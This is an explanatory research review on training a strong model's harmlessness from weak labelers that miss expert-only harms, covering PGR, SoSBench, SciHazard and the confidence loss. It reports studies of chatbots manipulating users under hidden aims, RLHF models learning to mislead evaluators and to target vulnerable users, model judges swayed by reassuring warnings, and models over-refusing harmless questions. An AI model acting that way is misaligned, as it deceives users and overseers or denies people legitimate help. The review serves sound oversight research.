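# Harms that only expert knowledge reveals: can a strong model learn harmlessness from a labeler who misses them?

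## How a strong model is trained on safety labels from a weaker judge

Companies train AI chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and many also use a separate model to screen users' messages and the chatbot's answers. Both kinds of training use thousands of requests labeled "harmful" or "permissible". The labels may come from a worker with no specialist training or from a smaller, cheaper AI model. The model trained on them may have far more knowledge of chemistry, medicine or psychology than the labeler. Some of the labels will be wrong, and the model may have enough knowledge to detect the errors.

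A request might read like a student's lab notes, asking for help with a preparation that keeps going wrong and mentioning the compound only by a specialist name. A layperson would take it for homework, but a chemist would recognize the name of a tightly regulated material and stop the request. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 test prompts that hide hazards in this way. The hazards come from government and international regulations, and the prompts use added synonyms, formulas and trade names that take domain knowledge to read. Even specialists need time for such judgments. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), doctoral candidates took an average of 1.47 hours to grade each hazardous science item. They scored several aspects of each item, which is more work than a yes-or-no judgment, but at that pace 10,000 items would take 14,700 hours.

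A labeler can miss manipulation even in text with no unfamiliar words. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, and it replies warmly, praises the user's sensitivity and suggests letting the friendship go quiet for a while. The user can't see that the chatbot has instructions to steer people toward withdrawal. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of similar manipulation with 233 people. In its emotional scenarios, 42.3% of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with an agent that had a hidden aim, compared with 12.8% with a neutral agent. Participants found the manipulative agent helpful about as often as the neutral one (86.4% and 87.1%).

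People are less swayed by manipulation when they know what to look for. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people take advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface named and explained the manipulative tactics during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less toward the objective. People in both trials were seeking advice, not labeling transcripts. A labeler who reads the same exchange without taking part in it may well do better, but the harm is clearly not obvious.

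### Override or suppression

The compound and the friendly advice are both examples of an *expert-only harm*, which someone with domain knowledge recognizes but the labeler, whether a person or a model, does not. When the labeler marks such an item "permissible", that is a *permissive error*. Suppose a knowledgeable model is trained on a dataset full of these errors and then sees a new request of the same kind. *Override* is when the model marks the request as harmful despite the training labels. *Suppression* is when it has the knowledge to recognize the harm but follows the permissive labels anyway.

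Either outcome is plausible, and researchers have argued for both. Training adjusts a model until its answers match the labels, and the label on the chemistry request is "permissible", so the obvious result is a model that allows such requests. But a large language model may already have a good grasp of what "harmful" means and which compounds are dangerous. The labels would then only have to point it to the right concept, and a few thousand correct labels on ordinary cases might do that despite the errors elsewhere. Some researchers expect something worse than suppression of this knowledge, with the model learning carelessness from the wrong labels and spreading it to other subjects. Others conclude that experts have to supply the missing judgments, whatever the training method.

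### The weak-to-strong setup

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the standard way to study the problem. Its experiments have three steps.

1. They fine-tune a small language model on correct labels, which means that they train an existing model further on one task. This is the *weak labeler*. It then labels a fresh set of examples, and its answers, mistakes included, are the *weak labels*.
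2. They fine-tune a much more capable model, the *strong student*, on the weak labels. The student gets no correct labels to compare them with.
3. They fine-tune the same capable model on correct labels. This gives the *strong ceiling*, a reference for how well the model can do the task when nobody misleads it.

The student's score usually falls between the other two, and the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, gives its position:

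PGR = (student − weak labeler) / (strong ceiling − weak labeler)

If the labeler scores 60%, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%, PGR is 0.5, or 50%. PGR is 1 if the student matches the ceiling, 0 if it only matches its labeler's score, and negative if it does worse than its labeler. A student that agrees with its labeler on every item therefore has a PGR of 0, and Burns and colleagues point out that a naively trained student should reach this complete agreement given unlimited training data. With limited data and brief training, their students almost always beat their labelers.

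The measure is still in use. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that Anthropic published, used it to grade AI agents searching for better training methods. On a dataset of preferences between chat answers, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine of the agents reached 0.97 in five days. When the team then tried one of the agents' better methods with a production model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Each figure is an average over a whole test set, which matters a good deal for expert-only harms.

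A small model stands in for the human labeler mainly because the worry concerns models that outclass their supervisors, and a small model supervising a large one reproduces that gap today. The setup is also convenient. It works with any pair of models and any task that has correct answers, and without human annotators a researcher can repeat the experiment quickly. Ansh explains in a post on the forum LessWrong that, to keep the stand-in fair, only the small model may train on correct labels for the task. The small model then has a decent idea of the task but limited ability, like a layperson who knows what harm is but has never studied chemistry.

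Burns and colleagues name two differences between their small-model stand-in and human labelers that could make their results too optimistic. They call the first imitation saliency, where *saliency* means how readily a model picks up a concept when the training signal fits several. A model trained on a large part of the internet has seen a great deal of lay opinion about what sounds dangerous, so "what a layperson would object to" may be a very easy concept for it to learn. It has had much less practice at predicting the errors of a small language model. Human labels might therefore produce more imitation than the experiments do.

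The other difference, called pretraining leakage, is that the student may have already seen the right answers in its pretraining text. This makes today's experiments too easy as a test of training a future model that knows things no human does. Leakage seems less of a problem for expert-only harms, because human experts have written about restricted compounds and manipulation tactics for decades, and a real student would have been trained on that writing too.

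### Who recognizes the harm

Not every harmful item can show override or suppression. It depends on who is able to recognize the harm.

| | Labeler recognizes it | Labeler misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Student can recognize it** | Both: the label is right and the student has no reason to depart from it | Student only: the label is wrong and the student could know better |
| **Student cannot recognize it** | Labeler only: the label teaches the student something | Neither: the label is wrong and the student has nothing to set against it |

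An openly violent request belongs in the top left. A threat in local slang that the student has never met belongs in the bottom left, where the student does well to trust the judge's label. A student that passes a harmful request in the bottom right lacks the knowledge to recognize the harm, so relying more on its own judgment would not help. This case is easy to mistake for one where the student suppresses what it knows. Expert-only harms belong in the top right, "student only", provided that the student has the expert's knowledge.

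In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) divide items in this way to study harmlessness training. They count a model as "knowing" an item if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer with confidence above 75%. The cutoff is a convention (they also report others), but the test is useful. If the strong model trained on correct labels (the strong ceiling) recognizes a harm that the student trained on weak labels accepts as harmless, ignorance does not explain the student's error. The "student only" cell worries them most, since a supervisor at the labeler's level cannot notice errors there.

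### Random mistakes and blind spots

What the student can learn also depends on the labeler's *error structure*, meaning whether its mistakes are random or follow from features of the request. If a labeler knows chemistry well but clicks the wrong button 6% of the time, about 94 of every hundred requests involving restricted compounds will have the right label. A student that learns the general pattern will also get the other six right, because nothing about those requests predicts the mistake.

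A labeler who doesn't recognize the specialist names makes a different sort of mistake, labeling nearly all of the hundred requests "permissible". The student then has no correct majority to generalize from, and the wrong labels form a consistent pattern that it can learn instead. Burns and colleagues call such errors "instance-dependent" and consider them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

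Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out mathematically for a simplified student, one that can only learn functions from a fixed linear space. With squared error and a single labeler, the student's error comes to

A + ‖Pe‖²

Here *e* is the labeler's error, *P* keeps only the part of it that the student can represent, and *A* is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits all of the labeler's error that it can represent and none of the rest. In one of their examples, two groups of labelers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 after learning from one group and 6 from the other.

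Fine-tuning a language model is not a linear operation, so the formula does not apply directly. For expert-only harms, it still suggests that a student able to recognize a restricted compound by its specialist name also has the knowledge it needs to learn the mistaken rule "requests with names like this are fine". A less knowledgeable student would have more trouble learning that rule, because to it the name is just a string of letters.

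### Ten thousand requests

An invented example shows how this affects the scores. A test set holds 10,000 requests, of which 2,000 are harmful. The harm is evident in 1,700 of them. The other 300 are expert-only harms. They form the *expert-only slice*, which an experimenter scores separately.

The weak labeler catches 1,615 of the 1,700 evident harms. It catches only 30 of the 300 in the slice, perhaps because a stray word looked alarming, and it wrongly flags 240 harmless requests. It therefore makes 85 + 270 + 240 = 595 mistakes, for an accuracy of 94.05%. Despite this high accuracy, 45% of its mistakes fall on the 3% of requests in the slice. A labeler with the same accuracy but purely random mistakes would get about 18 of those 300 wrong instead of 270.

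The strong ceiling, which is the strong model trained on correct labels, catches 285 of the 300 harmful requests in the slice and errs on 35 requests elsewhere, for an accuracy of 99.5%. So the model has the knowledge needed to recognize most of the harms in the slice.

Suppose that a student trained on the weak labels matches the ceiling outside the slice and copies the labeler inside it. It makes 35 + 270 = 305 mistakes and scores 96.95%. Its overall PGR is (96.95 − 94.05) / (99.5 − 94.05), or 53%. In the slice it catches 10% of the harms, just as the labeler does, so its PGR there is zero. Training has suppressed everything the student knew about expert-only harms that the labeler didn't, even though the overall PGR looks respectable.

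The opposite student would match the ceiling inside the slice, overriding the labeler's blind spot as fully as it can, and copy the labeler everywhere else.

| | Mistakes outside the slice (9,700 requests) | Mistakes in the slice (300 requests) | Accuracy | Overall PGR | PGR on the slice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak labeler | 325 | 270 | 94.05% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong ceiling | 35 | 15 | 99.50% | 100% | 100% |
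| Student that copies the labeler only in the slice | 35 | 270 | 96.95% | 53% | 0% |
| Student that copies the labeler only outside it | 325 | 15 | 96.60% | 47% | 100% |

On the overall score the student with the blind spot comes out slightly ahead of the student without it.

In this example, an overall PGR of 80% would show that the student had overridden some of the labeler's mistakes in the slice, because a student that copied all 270 could not exceed about 60% even if it were perfect everywhere else. That inference depends on the slice being fairly large. If the slice had only 30 requests and the mistakes elsewhere stayed the same, a student could copy every one of the labeler's mistakes in the slice and still reach an overall PGR of about 92%. The rarer a harm is, the more easily an average hides the student's failures on it, and some of the harms that experts worry about most are rare.

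The same problem arises with classifiers that fail on small groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) scores each group separately because large groups dominate overall accuracy. It notes that even the average of the group scores can rise while a minority group does not improve or gets worse. Distinguishing override from suppression therefore requires a separate score for the expert-only slice, with a strong ceiling measured on the same items.

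## Harms that non-experts miss, and how well strong models recognize them

Override and suppression both require that the weak labeler misses a harm and the strong student can recognize it. Few studies have directly checked whether this holds for specialist chemistry, though it seems obvious. Most measure something related, such as how often models answer dangerous requests, how well they grade the answers, or how much hazardous science they know.

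### Prompts that look harmless to a layperson

*SoSBench* contains 3,000 prompts about regulated hazards, and its designers wanted prompts that only an expert would find alarming. Jiang and colleagues started with regulatory documents in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology, from which experts picked out the terms for hazards. In chemistry they kept only materials with the highest rating for both flammability and instability. The team then searched scientific databases for each material's less familiar names and inserted all the names into templates for harmful requests.

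Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the requests over many rounds. They instructed it to make each request look innocuous to a general user but harmful to someone who knows the term, and to avoid alarming words such as "toxic" or "illegal" (the full instructions are in their appendix). Three other small models answered the rewritten requests, and an automated classifier checked the answers for harm. The team dropped any term for which none of the three models gave a harmful answer. The final set has 500 prompts per field.

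The *SoSBench* prompts are expert-only by design, but this doesn't prove that laypeople miss the harm. When GPT-4.1 rated how hard the prompts are to understand, it put 28.0% in the easiest category, where the request names the hazard in plain language. Another 62.2% used technical terms, formulas or codes, and 9.8% required professional knowledge. A careful layperson would probably catch a fair number of the plain-language prompts, and anyone with a search engine can look up a formula. The ratings also come from a model, not from laypeople who tried to label the prompts. To get an expert-only slice from *SoSBench*, an experimenter would have to collect the weak labels first and keep only the prompts that the labeler got wrong.

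There is more direct evidence on automated screening tools, which are a realistic choice of weak labeler. To find a reliable grader for their benchmark, Jiang and colleagues hand-labeled answers from six models as safe or unsafe, then compared several tools' judgments with these labels.

| Tool | Agreement with the human labels |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 44.2% |
| WildGuard, an open classifier | 62.0% |
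| LlamaGuard, an open classifier | 84.9% |
| GPT-5 with a detailed policy | 85.2% |

The moderation tool agreed with the labels less often than a coin toss would have, which is about half the time. It could barely detect this kind of harm. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers that a tool catches with the share of its flags that are right, was 0.08 out of 1. But LlamaGuard, which the team recommends to researchers on a small budget, was almost as good as GPT-5, so a cheap labeler doesn't necessarily miss these harms.

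One reason may be that the tools had the answer as well as the request. A formula can obscure the purpose of a request, but the harm is much easier to detect in an answer that spells out a dangerous procedure. The same labeler might well do worse on the requests alone.

### How often strong models answer such requests

Jiang and colleagues tested 26 models on the prompts and counted how often the answer violated a safety policy, with GPT-5 as the judge. These are some of the results from the version of the paper that they published in 2026:

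| Model | All six fields | Chemistry | Pharmacology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 10.6% | 15.8% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 12.2% | 41.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.8% | 23.8% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.0% | 34.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 31.4% | 85.0% |
| Grok 3 | 84.0% | 63.8% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 83.4% | 96.4% |

The newest of these models came out in August 2025, so the rates don't describe current systems. GPT-4.1 gave almost no harmful answers on AdvBench, an older benchmark of openly harmful requests, but it answered half of the *SoSBench* prompts harmfully. Its training against harmful requests evidently did not extend to the same hazards when prompts used their specialist names.

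GPT-4.1 may have had the knowledge to recognize the danger and complied anyway because its training rewarded helpfulness.

Comparing the same model with and without reasoning suggests that it often has the knowledge to recognize these hazards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 42.7% of the prompts when it answered immediately and 14.1% when it wrote out its reasoning first. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate fell from 23.7% to 10.6%. If both modes draw on the same stored knowledge, the models could have recognized many of the hazards they missed when answering immediately. The two modes may also differ in their safety training, which would explain part of the drop. This matters for the weak-to-strong setup because a student that must output only "harmful" or "permissible" cannot write out its reasoning first.

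More reasoning is not always better, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure rate rose from 12.5% to 16.7% when the team raised its reasoning budget from low to high. The judge also counted harmful content in the visible reasoning, so a longer chain of thought gave the model more chances to fail.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a pilot study to find out whether the safe answers were refusals or came from models that lacked the knowledge to give a dangerous answer. They asked five models whether they could answer harmless questions about the same specialist terms. For most of the safe answers, the model answered that it could. Refusals thus seem to come mainly from models with the relevant knowledge, if models' reports of their own knowledge can be trusted. The pilot doesn't establish how many of the *harmful* answers came from ignorance, which matters more for override.

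Specialist training did not help models avoid harmful answers. Jiang and colleagues tested six models with extra training in biology, chemistry, medicine or other sciences. The models' rates of harmful answers ranged from 59.3% to 91.5%, with a small biology model the highest. The team suspects that specialist training weakened earlier safety training in some of these models and that others had too little of it. A model can gain domain knowledge without becoming more inclined to heed the dangers it knows about.

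### What experts agree on

An override only counts as a success if the expert label is right, so it matters how much experts agree. In the *SciHazard* study, Li and colleagues had three doctoral candidates in the relevant field grade each of 173 dangerous scientific questions together with a model's answer. The grading took 1.47 hours per item. The graders checked the answer against the literature and separated real science from made-up claims. They then wrote down what an attacker could do with the answer and looked for missing steps.

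They gave scores only after that. *Executability*, from 1 to 4, is how close the answer comes to a workable plan. *Net-new risk*, also from 1 to 4, is how much the answer adds to publicly available information. Finally, they rated overall harm from 1 to 5.

The study measures agreement between graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.811 for executability and 0.768 for net-new risk, but only 0.568 for overall harm. The team attributes the low figure to experts weighing factors differently. One expert may worry more about a detailed recipe for something mildly dangerous, and another about a vague plan for something catastrophic.

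When the team calculated a harm score from its parts, agreement rose to 0.832. Some of that rise is automatic, because the formula multiplies each expert's scores for executability and net-new risk by a hazard level that is the same for all three graders. Still, agreement on each of the two scores is high enough to show that the experts were not guessing.

Even among experts, what counts as harmful is therefore less settled than the phrase "correct label" suggests. If a student departs from a permissive label, some experts may agree with the labeler. Items on which experts disagree are weak evidence about override, and an expert-only slice would be cleaner without them.

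### How close model judges come to the experts

Li and colleagues also asked several models to grade the same answers and compared their scores with the experts'. They used quadratic weighted kappa, a measure for ordered scales:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of its size, so a score two levels off weighs four times as much as a score one level off. Again, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each model graded the answers twice, first by simply giving a score and then by following a longer procedure with web searches and a checklist of what a workable plan would need.

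| Grader | Executability | Net-new risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts with each other | 0.820 | 0.775 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, unaided | 0.548 | 0.397 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, unaided | 0.486 | 0.305 |
| GPT-4o-mini, unaided | 0.296 | 0.410 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with procedure | 0.764 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, with procedure | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with procedure | 0.541 | 0.551 |

The unaided scores on executability fit the weak-to-strong setup's assumption that the stronger model judges better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model than GPT-4o-mini, came much closer to the experts' scores, while GPT-4o-mini was off by more than a full level on average. On net-new risk, however, GPT-4o-mini was marginally closer. Judging net-new risk requires a sense of what is easy to find in public, which greater scientific ability apparently doesn't provide. A researcher therefore can't assume that the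 stronger of two models is the better judge of every aspect of a harm, and where it isn't, the strong student has no superior knowledge to suppress.

The longer procedure closed most of the gap between the two better models and the experts. These models may already have had much of the knowledge and needed help to apply it, but they also got facts from web search, so the improvement doesn't show how much they knew by themselves.

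Another of the team's tests suggests that unaided model judges rate an answer largely by how it looks. The researchers took answers to 200 harmful questions and altered critical values, such as a temperature or a concentration, so that the procedures would no longer work. A chemist would consider the altered answers less dangerous, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, overall harm scores hardly changed. The researchers also added safety warnings to the answers without removing any harmful content. This cut the average score by 54% under StrongReject, an older scoring method that also relies on a model judge.

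These figures all concern answers, but the labelers and students in the weak-to-strong question often have to judge a request before anyone has answered it. *SciHazard* also offers some evidence on requests, because it rates the hazard of each question from 1 to 5. A committee of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) set most of these levels by majority vote, and human experts decided the ties and the cases where a model refused. On a sample of 360 questions, experts who worked independently with the same rules chose the same level as the committee 91.38% of the time and never differed from it by more than one level.

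This is much better than the models' performance on answers because the rules use a fixed table to set the level from the regulatory category of the material and the apparent intent of the question. The category comes from existing legal lists, so the committee had to identify it but didn't have to work out how dangerous anything was. Li and colleagues describe the task as applying rules, not as subjective judgment.

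So strong models can recognize the danger in a specialist request about as reliably as experts when given explicit rules for what to look for. A student trained on weak labels gets only examples, and the ones involving these dangers are labeled wrongly. The high agreement suggests that the student could know better, but not whether it would apply that knowledge unprompted.

### Alarm at the words alone

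*SciHazard* also contains 600 harmless questions that reuse the vocabulary of the dangerous ones, for instance in questions about emergency treatment or forensic testing. They show whether a model reacts to the danger or only to the terms. Li and colleagues report refusal rates for both kinds of question:

| Model | Refuses dangerous questions | Refuses harmless questions with the same terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
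| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% |

The first two models distinguished dangerous questions from harmless ones fairly well, but DeepSeek-R1 refused both kinds about equally often, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the harmless ones more often. If researchers had tested only dangerous questions, the last two models would have seemed to have a moderately good grasp of scientific hazards.

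A student model could produce the same illusion by learning to flag every request with an unfamiliar chemical name. It would score very well on an expert-only slice made up entirely of harms, but it would also block ordinary chemistry students and emergency doctors. Convincing evidence of override therefore requires a comparison with harmless requests that use the same vocabulary.

Low refusal rates are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 refused only 18.8% of the dangerous questions, but its answers to the rest had the lowest average harm score of the 19 standard models. It seems to have left out the dangerous details in many cases, which requires some ability to recognize them. o3 refused far more often, but its answers were among the most harmful.

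### Knowing the science and judging the danger

An exam is a more direct test of what models know. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores for 18 models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Two human experts working without reference materials averaged 43.3% on the 408 chemistry questions.

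All 18 models beat the experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 79.4%, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 78.9%. In biology, the experts scored 60.5%, and every model again did better, led by o4-mini at 87.7%. Two experts are a small baseline, and multiple-choice questions favor language models, which have read far more than any chemist and only have to pick an answer. Still, it would be hard to argue that strong models don't know about hazardous chemistry.

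Even two small models that can run on a single good graphics card, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 53.2% and 53.7% in chemistry, about ten points above the experts. Models of this size would usually play the labeler in the weak-to-strong setup, standing in for a layperson who has never heard of the compound, but they may have considerable knowledge of it. If such a model marks a dangerous request as permissible, it may be failing to use its knowledge, just as a stronger model might. The item would then belong in the cell where both parties could recognize the harm, and it would be a poor test of what a student does with knowledge that its labeler lacks.

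Models do less well at judging how dangerous something is. Shanghai AI Lab found that models scored between 30.0% and 47.7% on 675 multiple-choice questions about chemical toxicity and safety from ChemBench, a general chemistry test. They scored between 39.8% and 62.9% on predicting whether molecules are toxic. The strongest models did better at predicting whether a protein is toxic, with o4-mini scoring 91.0%. A model that knows how a hazardous material behaves may therefore be an unreliable judge of an unfamiliar molecule. This weakness matters less for expert-only harms involving *listed* materials, because the model only has to recall that the material is on a list.

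A model that knows more about chemical hazards doesn't necessarily refuse dangerous questions more often. When the lab asked the models explicitly dangerous chemistry questions, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92.7% of the time, despite having the lowest score on the hazardous-chemistry exam. Qwen 2.5 72B scored eleven points higher on the exam and refused 1.3% of the time.

The lab also plots an overall safety score for chemistry against capability and describes "a troubling pattern" of poor safety among capable models. The score is easy to misread because it averages five numbers, three of which are the model's *error* rates on the exams about hazardous chemistry and toxicity. Each right answer on those exams lowers the score, so a more knowledgeable model looks less safe even if it refuses just as many dangerous requests.

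The lab's second plot avoids this by using only refusals, and it shows a much weaker pattern. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between a model's score on the hazardous-chemistry exam and its average refusal rate is close to zero, at about 0.06. It rises to about 0.4 without Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest exam score and refused the most. Neither number is strong evidence, because there are only 18 models and several come from the same families. But the results give no evidence that knowledge by itself makes models refuse less, and little evidence that it reliably makes them refuse more.

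Exams and refusals both measure a model's behavior. A model might internally represent a request as harmful but respond as if it were harmless, and detecting this takes other methods.

### Removing the knowledge from the training data

Everything so far assumes that developers let their models learn about dangerous materials, but some may decide not to. They can filter hazardous material out of the data used for *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous collection of text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes such filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Users can train such a model to stop refusing, but it should be harder to make it explain something that it never learned.

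Filtering could remove the knowledge needed for an override, which would move an item from "student only" to "neither" in the four-cell table. If a developer builds a chatbot and a screening model from the same filtered base, the chatbot could be less able to help with an attack, but the screening model could also be less able to notice one.

The conflict may be only partial, because a model can recognize most regulated materials by knowing only their names and that they are restricted, while helping an attacker requires knowing how to make or use them. In principle, a filter could remove the instructions and leave the lists of restricted materials. How well this works depends on the filter, since articles that explain why a material is restricted often describe what it does.

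Another approach, called *unlearning*, is to remove knowledge after training. Jiang and colleagues tested two models that had undergone unlearning aimed at hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. For one of them, Mixtral, the rate of harmful answers fell from 79.2% to 57.2% on biology prompts, but only from 67.0% to 65.8% on chemistry prompts. Mixtral's score on a general knowledge exam fell by about one point. The other model, Zephyr, hardly became safer.

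The drop in biology shows why the rate of harmful answers is a poor measure of how well a model recognizes harm. A model that has lost the relevant knowledge can give a safe answer because it doesn't know the dangerous one. It may be no better at recognizing that the request is harmful, and possibly worse. Anyone who uses a filtered or unlearned model as the strong student should therefore measure that model's own strong ceiling. If they used the original model's ceiling, they would mistake missing knowledge for suppressed knowledge.

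### When the text influences the labeler

When a labeler misjudges a request about a restricted compound, the mistake comes from missing knowledge, and a short explanation from a chemist would correct it. Manipulative text, by contrast, can affect the judgment of the person assessing it. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' trial understood every word they read, yet they rated the manipulative agent as helpful about as often as the neutral one.

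Shanghai AI Lab recruited 8,913 people to discuss controversial topics with a model that posed as a helpful assistant but had instructions to move each person toward the opposite opinion. Depending on the model, between 41.1% and 63.1% of the conversations shifted the person's opinion in the intended direction. Some of these shifts will have been the result of honest persuasion. The lab didn't ask people to spot manipulation, so the study shows that models can influence people on a large scale but doesn't measure how often a labeler would miss manipulation.

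The problem gets worse if the text comes from a model whose training rewards human approval, as is common. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they approve of more likely. If labelers wrongly approve of some manipulative answers, the model will learn to produce more of the texts they misjudge. A chemistry student who asks about a restricted compound has no comparable way to find the labeler's blind spots.

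*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines this effect on question answering and programming, and argues that the usual training reward taught the model to persuade its evaluators even when it was wrong. To test this explanation, the researchers instead trained the model with a perfect reward, which gave credit for an answer only if it was correct and for a program only if it passed every test.

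Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the model no longer had any reason to write convincing explanations, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. Approval and correctness can therefore each rise without the other. The study is about mistakes in reasoning and code, not harm, but the labeler's position is similar, because someone who can't check an answer independently has to go by how convincing it is.

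In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained chatbots by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up ratings in real products. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

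If 2% of users are vulnerable, a labeler who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of seeing no vulnerable users. That labeler could label every conversation correctly and still conclude that the chatbot is harmless. The experiment used simulated users, so it shows what training can find if some people respond this way, but not how many real people do.

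Expertise protects only partly against manipulation. In Smith and colleagues' trial, even people who had just read an explanation of the tactics moved somewhat toward the model's hidden objective. A trained psychologist reading a transcript should do better than someone in the conversation. But some manipulation depends on facts that aren't in the transcript, such as the chatbot's hidden instructions or the user's situation. Without those facts, an expert or a strong model may be unable to tell manipulation from kind advice.

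It's also less clear how much strong models know about this kind of harm. The exams on hazardous knowledge cover biology and chemistry but don't test whether a model can spot manipulation in someone else's conversation. The models that changed the most minds in Shanghai are presumably good at using persuasive tactics, but recognizing those tactics is a separate skill. A model judge may also be open to influence. The safety warnings in the *SciHazard* test only added a reassuring tone, yet they halved one method's harm scores.

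## The case that the student's knowledge corrects the labels

Suppose a chemist joins a content-moderation team and learns the job from laypeople's past decisions. After a few hundred cases, she has worked out that the team blocks requests that could get people hurt. She then uses the chemistry she already knew to recognize and block a dangerous request about a restricted compound, even though her colleagues had allowed several like it.

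Burns and colleagues take an optimistic view of weak labels. They argue that the labeler only has to elicit what a strong student learned in pretraining and doesn't have to teach it anything new. The labels could hardly do more, since ten thousand yes-or-no labels hold at most 10,000 bits of information, about as much as a couple of paragraphs of text, and nobody could learn toxicology from that. The labels only have to select one of the concepts the student already has, and "harmful" should be easy to select because it comes up in so much human writing.

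But 10,000 bits are also more than enough to teach an exception, such as "requests with specialist names are fine", so the optimist has to show that students tend to learn the general concept without the exception.

### How much of the gap students recover

The main evidence comes from Burns and colleagues' experiments, which used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. The experiments covered 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

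On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and could barely write a coherent page. Larger students also copied fewer of the labeler's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

The chess results were less encouraging. PGR exceeded 40% when labeler and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest labelers. Some students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so training on the weak labels had reduced an ability they already had.

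Students did worst on the preference task, where they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is worrying for harmlessness, because developers use preference models, called *reward models*, to train chatbots, and judging an answer's harm is more like judging its quality than like solving a chess puzzle. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language tasks and the preference task as an open problem. They did find that first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any labels, raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, perhaps because it made the relevant concepts more salient.

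The language results may be partly due to pretraining leakage, but a smaller experiment with images avoids this problem because the student was pretrained without any labels. Burns and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on top of the student, using labels from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that got 56.6% of the test images right. The student got 64.2% right when trained with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 42%. So a student can improve on its labeler even if it wasn't taught the categories beforehand.

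None of these tasks involved specialist hazards, and all of the scores are averages.

### A loss that lets the student disagree

Burns and colleagues got their best language results by changing the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make small. Ordinary training penalizes the student whenever it departs from the weak label. Their *confidence loss* also rewards the student for committing to its own opinion:

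L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), h(x))

For a harmfulness task, the terms would mean the following.

- *f(x)* is the probability that the student gives to "harmful" for request *x*.
- *w(x)* is the labeler's probability for the same request.
- *h(x)* is the student's own opinion, rounded to a firm answer. It is 1 if *f(x)* is above a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise.
- CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from the target.
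- *α* sets how much the student's own opinion counts. It starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The formula is equivalent to training on a blended target, (1 − α) · w(x) + α · h(x). Suppose the labeler gives a chemistry request a 5% chance of being harmful, while the student gives it 60%. With a threshold of 50%, the student's prediction is rounded up to 1. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 1, or about 76%. Training then raises the student's estimate toward 76%, whereas ordinary training would lower it toward 5%.

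If the student had started at 40%, however, its prediction would round to 0 and the target would be about 1%. The confidence loss would then push it toward "permissible" even harder than the weak label does, because the loss reinforces whichever side of the threshold the student is already on. Since α starts at 0, the weak labels also dominate early in training and may push the student's estimate for an expert-only harm below the threshold before its own prediction has much weight.

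With the smallest labeler and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Most of the improvement came from the student copying fewer of the labeler's mistakes. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels it had trained on.

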